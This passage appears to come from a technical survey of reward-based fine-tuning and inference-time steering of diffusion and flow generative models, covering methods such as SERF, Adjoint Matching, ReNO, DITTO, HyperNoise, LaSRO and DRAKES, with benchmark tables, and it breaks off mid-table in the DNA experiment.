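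The noisy states no longer have to come from a stored path either. The method makes a picture with the ordinary deterministic sampler in 10 steps, then mixes it with fresh noise by the same formula as in pretraining. These states have exactly the right distribution only once the model has reached the optimum. Shin and colleagues therefore prove that the method has the same optimum as Adjoint Matching, but they don't guarantee that training reaches it.

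In the paper's experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Efficient Adjoint Matching reached a PickScore of 23.16 in 16 GPU-hours, while Adjoint Matching reached 23.00 in 64. The time spent computing the adjoint fell from 34.7 seconds per update to 0.4, and the peak memory for this step fell from 73.6 gigabytes to 1.6. Cutting Adjoint Matching's sampler from 40 steps to 10 didn't help, since it then took 80 GPU-hours to reach 23.03.

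### Keeping the deterministic sampler

*Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the memoryless noise and penalises the squared change in velocity under the ordinary deterministic sampler. This penalty stays finite without fresh noise, so training does change the outputs. The result is not exactly the tilted distribution, as the paper acknowledges, but training avoids the extreme noise at the start of sampling and converges faster.

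In the earlier one-dimensional example, the base is a standard normal distribution and the metric is highest at 3. If the penalty is set so that the customised mean is 2, the output for each starting noise moves two-thirds of the way from its original value to 3. This shrinks the standard deviation to 1/3 and the variance to 1/9, whereas the tilted distribution with the same mean has a variance of 1/3. A deterministic penalty can therefore reduce variety more than the tilt does for the same average output.

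Guo and colleagues also allow other penalties. With the squared penalty, the change in velocity is proportional to the adjoint, so the steps with the largest adjoints dominate. With a fourth-power penalty, the change is proportional to the cube root of the adjoint, so a step whose adjoint is eight times as large gets only twice the change. They save the most time by carrying the adjoint back through only the last few steps, which cut the time per update on the image model FLUX.2-Klein from 345 seconds to 32.

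VGG-Flow, which Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, introduced, has the same kind of deterministic objective but estimates the shift with a second network. Let V(x_t) be the best result still reachable from a noisy state, meaning the final score minus the penalty paid on the way. The best velocity there is

v_base(x_t) − ∇V(x_t)/β

where β is the weight of the penalty. V obeys a standard equation of control theory, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which links its change over time to its slope at each state. VGG-Flow starts from a rough guess at ∇V, the metric's gradient at the one-step estimate, and adds a small trainable correction. One loss trains the correction to satisfy the equation along sampled paths, and another makes it agree with the metric's true gradient at finished pictures.

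Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 for 400 updates with each of two methods, ReFL and VGG-Flow. On the LAION aesthetic predictor, ReFL raised the score from 5.99 to 10.00, but diversity fell from 23.1 to 5.6. VGG-Flow raised the score only to 8.24, but diversity fell only to 22.1. On PickScore, the two methods scored almost the same (23.21 for VGG-Flow and 23.19 for ReFL), and VGG-Flow's pictures were somewhat more varied.

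### One loss for many methods

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that Adjoint Matching, VGG-Flow, ReFL, DRaFT-K and several reinforcement learning methods all fit one loss. Its main term is

‖s_new(x_t) − (s_base(x_t) + guidance)‖²

Here s is the gradient of the log-density of noisy states, which equals −ε̂/σ_t for a network that predicts noise. Researchers call s "the score", hence the paper's title, but it is unrelated to a metric's score. The ideal guidance is ∇V(x_t)/β, where V is now the value function for which exp(V/β) tilts the distribution of noisy states. An optional second term keeps each update close to the previous version of the model.

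In this form, DRaFT-K sets the guidance to zero at all but the last K steps. The main remaining choices are how to estimate the guidance and how strongly to apply it at each noise level.

Guidance computed from the metric's gradient at a one-step estimate of the output has low variance, since it doesn't depend on random continuations of the sampling. But it is biased at very noisy states, where the one-step estimate is an average over many possible outputs. Suppose the outputs are always −1 or 1, and the metric is 0 up to x = 0.5 and then rises to 1 at x = 1. At a state equally likely to lead to either output, the one-step estimate is 0. The metric is flat there, so the guidance is zero, although a push towards 1 would raise the expected score. Near the end of sampling, the one-step estimate is close to the real output and the bias disappears.

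Methods that use only scores have the opposite weakness, becoming less reliable near the end of sampling. They add random noise at a step, finish the picture, multiply its score by the added noise, and average over many attempts. With enough attempts, this gives the right direction at any noise level. But to get a slope, the method has to divide by the size of the added noise, which is small near the end. When the noise is a tenth as large, the random error in the slope is about ten times as large, and reducing the error to its earlier level takes about a hundred times as many attempts.

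Lee and colleagues checked both weaknesses on a two-dimensional problem where they could calculate the ideal guidance. They also found that, with few attempts, a biased method that ran only part of the way to the finished output could have a smaller total error than an unbiased one that ran to the end.

VGG-Flow's second network is meant to remove the bias of the one-step gradient. Lee and colleagues found that the correction it learns is negligible, so in practice VGG-Flow still follows a biased estimate.

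By the same analysis, most gradient-based methods apply little guidance at very noisy states because their estimates are bad there. Guo and colleagues cite this pattern to support training only the last steps. Lee and colleagues conclude instead that the estimates should be improved, because early steps determine what a picture shows. They argue that the problem went unnoticed because researchers mostly tested these methods on aesthetic metrics. When they used HPSv2.1 with prompts that specify objects, numbers and positions, the older designs did much worse.

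To fix this, they compute the metric's gradient at the finished picture and apply it directly at the noisy states that led there, giving more weight to the very noisy ones. This raised the metric substantially faster on both a flow model and a diffusion model. In the results below, RSM refers to this version.

### Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning

Passaro and colleagues go one step further in *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, or SERF, by replacing the noisy states on the sampling path with re-noised ones. The loss is

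‖v_new(x_t) − (v_base(x_t) − c · ∇r(x_0))‖², with x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

where c sets the strength of the pull and ε is fresh noise. One update in their main experiments works as follows:

1. Make 64 finished pictures with the current model, using the ordinary deterministic sampler and 10 steps.
2. Compute ∇r(x_0) once for each picture and store it.
3. Re-noise each picture four times, at random noise levels, with low levels more likely than high ones.
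4. At each of the 256 noisy states, run the base network, subtract c · ∇r(x_0), and train the customised network towards the result.

If the metric is brightness, step 4 trains the model toward a velocity that leads to a slightly brighter picture from every noisy state. The stored gradients can be reused for several updates, with new noise each time, so the metric's gradient has to be computed only once per picture. This saves the most compute when the metric is a large network such as a VLM.

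The simplification lies in using ∇r(x_0) unchanged at every noise level. The exact direction at a noisy state is

average of Jᵀ · ∇r(x_0) over the pictures that could follow from x_t

where J is the Jacobian of the finished picture with respect to x_t. SERF replaces J with the identity matrix, as if any small change to a noisy state carried through to the finished picture unaltered. This is nearly true close to the end of sampling and can be far off near the start. In the earlier one-number example, where each of 50 steps multiplied the state by 1.2, the true factor from the starting noise was about 9,100, and SERF would use 1.

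A wrong factor matters less than a wrong direction, because c and the choice of noise levels can partly correct the factor. Passaro and colleagues prove that the averaged gradient lies within 90 degrees of the exact direction if the pictures that could follow from a noisy state are normally distributed with a fixed spread. In that case, a small step along the averaged gradient raises the expected score. Real pictures don't satisfy this assumption, so the researchers also measured the angle on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before any training.

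At t ≈ 0.15, the gradient from a single finished picture was almost at right angles to the best estimate of the exact direction, with a cosine below 0.1. Averaging the gradient over 16 continuations from the same noisy state raised the cosine to about 0.3, which is high in a space of about 65,000 dimensions. The averaged gradient matters more because a network trained on squared error learns the average of its targets. At high noise levels, two independent estimates of the exact direction disagreed, so the test can't measure how good the approximation is there.

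SERF also doesn't produce the exact tilted distribution. If the base distribution is normal with equal variance in every direction and the metric is linear, SERF does produce a tilted distribution, but the tilt has a different strength than intended, about 1.25 times as strong when the variance is 1. Passaro and colleagues derive a weighting over time that would make the tilt exact for any metric on this kind of base distribution. They don't use it because it goes to zero as the picture nears completion, when the model produces the fine detail.

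### Comparison at equal PickScore

For each method, Passaro and colleagues chose the training checkpoint closest to a target PickScore of 23.45, then compared the methods on everything else. Comparing them after the same number of updates would mostly show which one changes the model most per update. They trained LoRAs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for up to 300 updates, repeated each run with three random seeds, and generated 16 pictures for each of 200 new prompts.

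| Method | PickScore | FID from the base model (lower is closer) | Diversity | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.54 | – | 0.128 | 0.290 |
| DRaFT-LV | 23.42 | 221 | 0.063 | 0.274 |
| VGG-Flow | 23.37 | 181 | 0.102 | 0.284 |
| Adjoint Matching | 23.31 | 192 | 0.059 | 0.293 |
| RSM | 23.42 | 173 | 0.097 | 0.285 |
| SERF | 23.45 | 145 | 0.095 | 0.297 |

The FID here compares the customised model's pictures with the base model's pictures for the same prompt, and is averaged over prompts. It therefore measures how much customisation has changed the model, not how realistic its pictures are. The values are much larger than the FIDs below 1 mentioned earlier, at least partly because each comparison uses so few images. Customisation is supposed to change the model, so a lower FID is better here only because the PickScores are about equal, which means SERF achieved about the same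 gain with less change. A model trained to paint in watercolour would have to change more, and its FID would be higher.

SERF has the lowest FID and the highest CLIPScore, while VGG-Flow and RSM keep slightly more variety. DRaFT-LV, which trains only the last step, moved furthest from the base model, and its images no longer match the prompts as well.

Adjoint Matching's pictures varied least and were further from the base model than SERF's. This is surprising because Adjoint Matching is the only method in the table that aims at the exact tilt, which has the smallest KL for a given average score. Presumably it had not reached its optimum within 300 updates. The strength Passaro and colleagues chose for it was also the largest they tried, so a wider search might have found a better one.

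Adjoint Matching did beat SERF on other measures. It scored 0.335 against 0.324 on HPSv2 and 1.43 against 1.21 on ImageReward, both held-out preference metrics. On 200 GenEval prompts, it got 70.8% of pictures right, compared with 69.0% for SERF, 63.3% for the base model and 56.1% for DRaFT-LV. When HPSv2.1 was the training metric, SERF did better, with 67.4% against 60.8% for Adjoint Matching.

To find out why SERF does better than RSM, Passaro and colleagues ran a version that differed from RSM only in re-noising the finished pictures. It gave clearly better combinations of score and quality than RSM. They attribute this to re-noised states resembling those the base model was pretrained on. Re-noising also means a shorter sampling path doesn't reduce the number of training states. SERF still worked with 5 sampling steps instead of 10, and each update took 26% less time.

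They also tried a metric unrelated to preference, the JPEG reconstruction error that Clark and colleagues had used to get simple pictures. At about the same error, SERF's pictures scored 0.291 on HPSv2.1 and DRaFT-LV's scored 0.257, and several of the other methods blurred or shrank the subject. RSM was close behind SERF, at 0.286.

The differences in training time are larger than most of the differences in quality. An update took 8.9 seconds with SERF, 9.0 with RSM, 33 with DRaFT-LV, 73 with Adjoint Matching and 127 with VGG-Flow. Adjoint Matching needed roughly 13 times as much training time as SERF to reach the same improvement in HPSv2.1, and 8 times as much for PickScore. A full SERF run took about three GPU-hours. The comparison leaves out Efficient Adjoint Matching, which removes most of the computation that makes Adjoint Matching slow, so SERF's speed advantage over the best method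 that targets the exact tilt is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

Passaro and colleagues note that rescaling ∇r(x_0) cannot correct an error in its direction. Reusing each finished picture saves sampling time, but training still needs a varied set of pictures. They tested only one text-to-image model, so they did not establish how well the identity approximation holds for other generators or kinds of output.

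## Changing the noise, the prompt embedding or the sampling path instead of the weights

The metric's gradient can also steer one run of the base model, with the weights fixed, by changing the starting noise, the prompt embedding or the network's predictions during sampling. This suits someone who wants a single output, such as a picture of a rare bird or a piece of music with a given melody, and doesn't need a model that produces it every time.

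### Guidance along the sampling path

Guidance adjusts the predicted noise at every sampling step. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, did this with a classifier that gives the probability of a class y from the noisy state x_t:

ε̂_new = ε̂ − σ_t · ∇ ln p(y | x_t)

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The gradient of the log-density of noisy states is −ε̂/σ_t. To restrict sampling to class y, one adds the gradient of ln p(y | x_t), then multiplies the sum by −σ_t to turn it back into a noise prediction. Scaling the classifier's gradient by more than 1 strengthens the pull towards the class, roughly as a smaller β would. Dhariwal and Nichol describe the method as trading diversity for fidelity.

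The classifier has to work on noisy images, but ordinary classifiers are trained on clean ones, so someone has to train a new classifier on images at every noise level. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removes the classifier by mixing the generator's predictions with and without the prompt. Most text-to-image models now use this method, but it strengthens only the conditions that the generator already accepts and cannot incorporate a new metric.

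Universal Guidance, which Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, introduced, accepts any differentiable loss L designed for clean images. It applies the loss to the one-step estimate x̂_0:

ε̂_new = ε̂ + s(t) · ∇L(x̂_0)

The gradient is taken with respect to x_t, so computing it requires backpropagation through the metric and one call to the network. The strength at each step is set by s(t). Bansal and colleagues used s(t) = 10σ_t with CLIP as the metric.

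If this pull is too weak, raising s(t) tends to spoil the image before it satisfies the metric. Universal Guidance therefore has an optional second part. It takes several gradient steps on the one-step estimate itself to search for a change Δ that lowers the loss, then subtracts (α_t/σ_t) · Δ from the predicted noise. For example, if α_t = 0.6, σ_t = 0.8 and a pixel should be 0.08 brighter, the predicted noise falls by 0.06. These gradient steps take little compute because they don't pass through the generator. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) uses both parts to impose constraints on crystals.

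Guided images also tended to contain artefacts. Bansal and colleagues reduced them by adding noise back after each sampling step and repeating the step, eight times for CLIP. This increases sampling time in proportion to the number of repeats.

The weak point is the one-step estimate, which early in sampling blends the possible final pictures together. If a very noisy state could lead to a picture with one kangaroo on either the left or the right, the estimate shows a faint kangaroo on each side. A detector's gradient may then strengthen both, although the finished picture should contain only one.

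In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) guided Stable Diffusion with classifiers for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models, and compared the results with real photographs of each class. Guidance through the one-step estimate made the FID worse by 6.1% for birds, 0.3% for dogs and 13.7% for aircraft.

### Optimising the starting noise

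Instead of guessing the finished picture, one can generate it, score it, and carry the gradient all the way back to x_T. The method of Wallace and colleagues, DOODL, repeats the following steps:

1. Run all 50 sampling steps with the reversible sampler EDICT.
2. Score 16 random crops of the finished picture.
3. Backpropagate to the starting noise and move it a little, limiting the gradient for each number to 0.001.
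4. Rescale the noise to its original length.

The last step keeps the noise similar to what the generator was trained on. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers with variance 1, so its length (the square root of the sum of squares) is almost always within 2 or 3 of √16,384 = 128. The right length doesn't guarantee plausible noise, however, since a vector with a 1 in every place also has length 128.

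With the same classifiers, DOODL improved the FID by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft. The exact gradient seems to matter most for fine features of this kind. When the metric was the LAION aesthetic predictor, people preferred DOODL's picture in 48% of comparisons and the one-step method's in 45%. Wallace and colleagues suggest that this predictor gives high scores to vivid colour and contrast, which a rough gradient can produce.

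DOODL can also use a photograph as part of the metric. Wallace and colleagues tried to generate a particular dog in new settings by rewarding images that were close to a photograph of it in CLIP's image space. At least two of the three raters judged 14% of DOODL's images successful, against 2% for unguided sampling. This experiment took five times as many updates as the others. DOODL is a poor substitute here for DreamBooth, which can generate any number of pictures of the dog after five minutes of training.

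Pan and colleagues ran the dog experiment with AdjointDPM, their adjoint method. Given the prompt "Cairn", a breed of terrier, Stable Diffusion can draw a dog but often gets its shape or coat wrong. A classifier trained to tell breeds apart scored the finished picture, and AdjointDPM used the classifier's gradient to adjust the noisy states over 30 rounds of 31 sampling steps each. The FID per class fell by 7.1%, compared with 5.3% for DOODL. AdjointDPM also needed less memory, 19.6 gigabytes compared with DOODL's 23.2.

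The difference between 7.1% and 5.3% is weak evidence that AdjointDPM guides better. Both experiments generated images from only four random seeds, and FID is unreliable for small sets. Pan and colleagues say they ran DOODL with 31 sampling steps, but their figure for it matches the one Wallace and colleagues had published for 50 steps.

### One-step generators

Backpropagating through a full chain of sampling steps makes noise optimisation slow and its gradient unstable. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by using distilled generators, which other researchers had trained to imitate a slow diffusion model in a single step. The gradient then passes through the network only once.

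ReNO makes 50 gradient steps on the starting noise. Its metric is a weighted sum of ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, plus a term that keeps the noise at a plausible length:

K(x_T) = (d − 1) ln‖x_T‖ − ‖x_T‖²/2

where d is the number of values in x_T. This term is highest at a length of √(d − 1), so it does the same job as DOODL's rescaling. ReNO returns the best-scoring picture from the whole search, not necessarily the last one.

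ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds per image on one A100. When Eyring and colleagues ran ReNO and DOODL with the same CLIP metric, ReNO raised the score by 0.12 in 10 seconds, while DOODL raised it by 0.03 in 20 minutes. With all four metrics, ReNO raised the GenEval score of the one-step model SD-Turbo from 0.49 to 0.62. GenEval scores images with an object detector that was not used in the optimisation.

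The pictures also became more varied. The average similarity between SD-Turbo's pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.38 to 0.25 on an LPIPS-based measure, about the level of the 50-step model it was distilled from. This is surprising because optimising for a score usually reduces variety. Eyring and colleagues suggest that optimisation pushes the noises away from the centre of their distribution, making them differ more from one another.

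Part of ReNO's gain comes from spending more time on each picture. In a later comparison on the one-step model SANA-Sprint, ReNO reached 0.81 on GenEval in 30 seconds. Generating many pictures and keeping the best-scoring one reached 0.79 in 15 seconds, without gradients. *CARINOX* (2025) combines the two approaches by starting the gradient search from several noises. It also clips each metric's gradient separately before adding the gradients together, so that the largest one doesn't dominate every update.

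### Loudness and melody as metrics

Music shows what noise optimisation can do when the metric describes a detailed pattern in time. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024), in *DITTO*, work with a diffusion model that generates six-second clips as spectrograms, pictures of how much energy each frequency has at each moment. A second network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. For loudness, the metric takes the average energy of the sound over short windows, converts it to decibels, smooths the result and compares it with a curve the user has drawn:

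L = ‖loudness(x_0) − target curve‖²

For melody, it measures the energy in each of the twelve notes of the scale over time and treats these energies as a classifier's scores for the note that should sound at each moment. A third metric compares every moment with every other and can be used to steer the music towards a form such as ABBA, in which the last section returns to the sound of the first.

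DITTO samples in 20 steps and uses gradient checkpointing to carry the gradient back to the starting noise. It updates the noise up to 70 times for loudness and up to 150 times for melody or form. The times in the table are for the loudness task. FreeDoM is a guidance method that uses the one-step estimate. Music ControlNet adds modules to the generator and trains them on labelled examples of loudness and melody instead of using a metric.

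| Method | Training (GPU-hours) | Seconds per clip | Loudness error | Correct melody notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.6 | 40.8 | 10.5% |
| FreeDoM | 0 | 2.9 | 23.3 | 31.5% |
| DOODL | 0 | 207 | 4.8 | 81.6% |
| DITTO | 0 | 82 | 4.8 | 82.6% |
| Music ControlNet | 576 | 1.5 | 38.4 | 81.4% |

DITTO controls melody as well as the trained method does, without labelled examples. It gives about the same control as DOODL in less than half the time, and its clips match the requested genre and mood better. FreeDoM did slightly better than DITTO on musical form, so FreeDoM's one-step estimate doesn't always make results worse.

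Music ControlNet's loudness error is large partly because the error measures exact decibels, while Novack and colleagues found that the model follows only the shape of the target curve. When they changed DITTO's metric to the correlation between the target and output curves, DITTO also followed the shape closely (a correlation of 0.90, up from 0.62), but its error in decibels rose to 60.9. Making this change in DITTO takes one line of code, whereas Music ControlNet would have to be retrained.

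Random starting noise can encode a melody because sampling settles coarse structure first, and loudness, melody and form are coarse patterns in a spectrogram. Novack and colleagues tested this by generating clips with random prompts, either from one shared starting noise or from different ones. Clips that shared a starting noise were significantly more alike in all three features.

An optimised noise is therefore somewhat useful for later clips. When Novack and colleagues reused it with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, the loudness error was 13.8 with the original prompt and 24.5 with random prompts, compared with 40.8 for the base model. Adding FreeDoM's guidance reduced the errors to 11.2 and 17.0.

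### Networks that predict the optimised noise

A more thorough way to reuse the search is to train a network to produce its result directly. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) train a network f, called HyperNoise, that adds a correction to any starting noise before the frozen one-step generator G turns it into a picture. The loss is

½‖f(x_T)‖² − r(G(x_T + f(x_T)))

The first term approximates the KL divergence between the corrected noise and ordinary noise. It would equal that divergence exactly if f added the same vector to every noise. In general, the approximation depends on f changing slowly with its input. Let ℓ be the most that f's output can change per unit change in its input. For noise made up of 16,384 numbers, the paper's theorem bounds the error at less than 1 nat when ℓ is 0.01, but only at 88 nats when ℓ is 0.1.

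This penalty also limits how much the pictures change, because when two noise distributions pass through the same generator, the KL between the outputs is at most the KL between the noises. This bound doesn't apply when tuning the weights of a one-step generator, because the generator itself changes.

HyperNoise is a LoRA on the generator's own network, so memory holds only one copy of the full network. Eyring and colleagues trained it on about 70,000 prompts with the same four metrics as ReNO. The table gives GenEval scores, with the time per image in brackets.

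| Generator | Base model | HyperNoise | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell, four steps | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | 0.76 (40 s) |

So the network keeps about half of the search's gain and adds only a fraction of a second. On SANA-Sprint, training an ordinary LoRA on the weights with the same metrics lowered the GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67, and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four sampling steps. The LoRA apparently had no penalty comparable to HyperNoise's, so this doesn't prove that changing the noise works better than changing the weights.

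Other methods learn the correction without the metric's gradient. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to learn a distribution of starting noises, and finds the largest gains when sampling takes few steps. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains a network much like HyperNoise using only the metric's scores.

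### Learning a piece of prompt

The text embedding is the easiest input to reuse, because a user can add it to any prompt. Pan and colleagues learned embeddings for visual effects such as a blurred background, known to photographers as bokeh. They generated a picture from a base prompt, then generated a target picture x* by adding the keyword "bokeh". The optimisation looks for an embedding e that produces the same effect without the keyword:

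minimise ‖Φ(x_T, {c_base, e}) − x*‖² over e

where Φ is again the whole sampler. The weights and the starting noise stay fixed.

Textual Inversion needs several pictures to separate a concept from its surroundings, but this method needs only one pair. The base prompt and the starting noise determine most of the picture, so the embedding only has to supply the effect. An embedding learned from a picture of Totoro, a cartoon character, also blurred the background behind dogs. Another reproduced a manual conversion to black and white. Pan and colleagues show these results only as example images, so it is unknown how reliably the effects transfer.

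This metric still contains a target picture. *ReNeg* (2024) learns an embedding from a preference model alone. It works on the negative prompt, a text that describes what the picture should avoid. Samplers usually combine two predictions at each step:

ε̂ = w · ε̂(x_t, prompt) + (1 − w) · ε̂(x_t, negative prompt)

With a typical w of 7.5, the second prediction has a weight of −6.5, so changing the negative prompt has a strong effect. *ReNeg* starts from the embedding of an empty prompt and follows HPSv2.1's gradient, averaged over many prompts. The result is a small file that improves pictures for any prompt and should also work with other generators that use the same text encoder.

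### Reach and cost

Changing the starting noise keeps every output within what the frozen generator can make. Eyring and colleagues illustrated this in *ReNO* with a metric that rewards one colour and penalises the other two. A solid blue image would score highest, but after ten updates the search had produced a blue car, and the background began to change only after that. In the HyperNoise experiments, training a LoRA on the weights with a similar metric for redness produced images that no longer looked like photographs, while HyperNoise's images became redder and stayed realistic.

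Guidance is riskier because it overrides the network's predictions and can lead to noisy states unlike any in training. Optimising the prompt embedding doesn't override the predictions, but the result may not correspond to any words, so it can produce effects that are hard to describe. Only changing the weights can teach the generator to produce something it can't produce from any input.

A search can fool the metric even when the weights are frozen. Pan and colleagues looked for starting noises that would make a classifier mislabel a picture while leaving it visually similar. They changed each number in the noise by at most 0.8 and succeeded with 51.2% of 830 pictures.

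Which option takes the least compute depends on how many outputs the user wants. In the music comparison, DITTO could generate about 25,000 clips in the 576 GPU-hours it took to train Music ControlNet. Training on a metric takes far less compute. A SERF run takes about three GPU-hours, enough for ReNO to make roughly 200 to 500 pictures. SERF and ReNO use different generators, so this is only a rough guide, but someone who wants thousands of pictures from one metric would do better to train weights or a noise network. For a handful of pictures, or a new melody each time, changing the input takes less compute.

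## When there is no usable gradient

Every method so far uses the slope of the score with respect to each number in the output. Some metrics have no such slope, and for others it is zero or misleading. In other cases the metric is fine, but the output consists of letters or words, which can't change by small amounts.

### Where the gradient gets lost

Object counts and file sizes in bytes have no usable gradient. A simulator may be a closed program that takes a design and returns a number, with no access to the steps in between. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) uses a text-alignment metric that also lacks a usable gradient. One network writes a caption for the picture, and another compares the caption with the prompt. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the caption unchanged and occasionally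 swaps one word for another.

A threshold, like the 1-or-0 brightness score, has a slope of zero on both sides of the jump. A classifier's slope can also be nearly zero when it is very sure of its answer. The classifier turns an internal value z into a probability p = σ(z), whose slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). At z = −10, the probability is about 0.005% and the slope is about 0.00005, so the pictures that most need to change produce almost no gradient.

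In a chaotic simulation, the slope is huge instead. For example, suppose the rule x → 4x(1 − x) is applied thirty times to a number between 0 and 1. Each step roughly doubles a small difference, so the slope of the result is typically around a billion. The result rises and falls about 540 million times as the starting number goes from 0 to 1. The slope is correct, but it holds only for changes of about a billionth or less, so it can't be used to find a larger change that would help. The same growth, in a less extreme form, makes full backpropagation through a sampler hard to use.

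With DNA or text, the metric can be an ordinary neural network with a good gradient, and the generator's probabilities for the next letter are differentiable too. But the sampler then draws one letter from those probabilities, and this step has no usable gradient. If the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the drawn letter nearly always stays the same.

### Rewriting the metric

The easiest remedy is to replace the metric with a smooth approximation. Clark and colleagues argue that many metrics are differentiable or can be approximated by a function that is, and that using reinforcement learning in these cases discards useful information. Their own smooth replacements include a differentiable version of JPEG and the use of detection scores instead of counts.

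Taking the logarithm of the over-confident classifier's output is enough to give a usable gradient, as with the yes-or-no questions to a VLM. At z = −10, the slope of the logarithm is almost 1.

A threshold also has to be smoothed. Suppose a molecule fails if two atoms are closer than 0.975 ångströms. The smooth version could be σ((d − 0.975)/0.05), where d is the distance in ångströms. At d = 0.9, its value is 0.18 and its slope is about 3 per ångström. At d = 0.5, the slope is only 0.0015 per ångström because the function has flattened out again. Taking the logarithm helps here as well, giving a slope of about 20 per ångström.

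The rewritten metric differs slightly from the original. Jia and colleagues also use a metric that uses a vision-language model to check whether each object in the prompt is present and has the right attribute, counting each "yes" as 1. The benchmark that inspired this metric instead averages the model's raw scores for "yes", which vary smoothly. But a generator can raise that average by making details that are already correct more obvious, without changing the count.

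### Training a surrogate

If nobody can rewrite the metric, a neural network can learn to imitate it, as in the bicycle experiment, where a surrogate learned from 4,500 simulated frames. Jia and colleagues do this for image generators with a method called LaSRO. Their surrogate s reads the compressed code instead of the finished picture, so its gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder. It consists of the encoder half of a small diffusion model plus a few layers that output a single number. Its training repeats three steps:

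1. Generate several pictures for a prompt and score them with the true metric.
2. Keep the best picture and the worst.
3. Adjust the surrogate to lower −ln σ(s(best) − s(worst)).

This is the formula for fitting a preference model, with the true metric in place of the human raters. It uses only the metric's ranking of the pictures, so the metric can change in jumps. When the metric is coarse, all the pictures for a prompt may get the same score, so Jia and colleagues generate six per prompt to make a difference more likely.

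Once the surrogate works, its gradient can train the generator. This training changes the generator's pictures, and the surrogate may be inaccurate on the new ones, so LaSRO keeps updating the surrogate. For the yes-or-no metric, LaSRO alternates 10 generator updates with 20 surrogate updates on newly scored pictures.

In the main experiment, Jia and colleagues treated ImageReward as a black box and trained a fast generator that samples in two steps. Its score on prompts from a different collection rose from 0.781 to 0.998. Because ImageReward does have a gradient, they could also train with that gradient, and the surrogate did better. They think this is partly because the surrogate tolerates noise in the metric.

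Training the surrogate requires data, though not examples of the concept. LaSRO used about 840,000 text prompts, and the generator made the pictures itself. The first stage of training took about 12 hours on eight H100 processors. For the two metrics without gradients, Jia and colleagues trained this surrogate for another 2,000 or 10,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for the original. They also used 700,000 captioned pictures from a slower model, SDXL, in a loss that preserves the generator's ability to sample in two steps.

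All the scores have to come from the true metric. Scoring is fast when the metric is a neural network, but if each score takes an hour of simulation or a week in a laboratory, collecting the scores would probably take most of the time.

### Relaxing discrete choices

For DNA and text, one can keep the metric and soften the choice of letter with Gumbel-softmax. This method starts from another way to draw a letter with given probabilities π. For each letter i, it draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes g_i = −ln(−ln u), and adds it to ln π_i. It then picks the letter with the largest total. Each letter is still picked with exactly probability π_i, but all the randomness is now in the numbers g_i, which don't depend on the network.

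Picking the largest total is still a jump, so Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a mixture of letters:

x_i = exp((ln π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ln π_j + g_j)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how close the mixture is to a single letter. Here is one draw:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability π | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ln π | −0.69 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −2.30 |
| Random g | 0.10 | 1.50 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
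| Total | −0.59 | −0.11 | −1.91 | −1.90 |
| Mixture at τ = 1 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mixture at τ = 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

C has the largest total, so the ordinary sampler would output C. Suppose the metric is 1 for A and 0 for any other letter. C scores 0, and the slope of its score is also 0. The mixture at τ = 1 scores 0.32, and raising ln π for A raises this score at a rate of 0.32 × 0.68, or about 0.22. Training on this draw can therefore make the network more likely to output A.

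At τ = 0.2 the mixture is closer to a real letter and the rate is 0.38. At τ = 0.05 the mixture is almost pure C and the rate is about 0.001. A low temperature therefore gives realistic sequences but hardly any gradient, except when two letters nearly tie, where the gradient becomes very large. A common compromise is to score the real letter and use the gradient of the mixture in the backward pass.

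Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, apply this to diffusion models that start with every position of a sequence blank and fill in the letters over many steps. Their method, DRAKES, softens every draw and backpropagates the metric's gradient through the later part of sampling. It also has a KL penalty, so its ideal result is the tilted distribution. (The algorithm as printed adds the random numbers to π instead of ln π, apparently by mistake, since only the logarithm gives the right probabilities.)

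Their DNA experiment aimed to generate 200-letter sequences that strongly activate genes in HepG2, a human liver cell line. The metric was a network trained on part of a collection of about 700,000 laboratory measurements. They evaluated the results with a second network of the same design, trained on different chromosomes, and with an independent classifier that predicts whether the cell's DNA would be open and accessible at the sequence, as it should be if the sequence is active. The last column compares the frequencies of three-letter patterns in the generated sequences with those in the most active 0.1% of the measured sequences.

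| Method | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.06 |
| Classifier guidance for discrete models | 3.30 | 0.0% | −0.07 |
| Training on labelled sequences | 5.04 | 92.1% | 0.75 |
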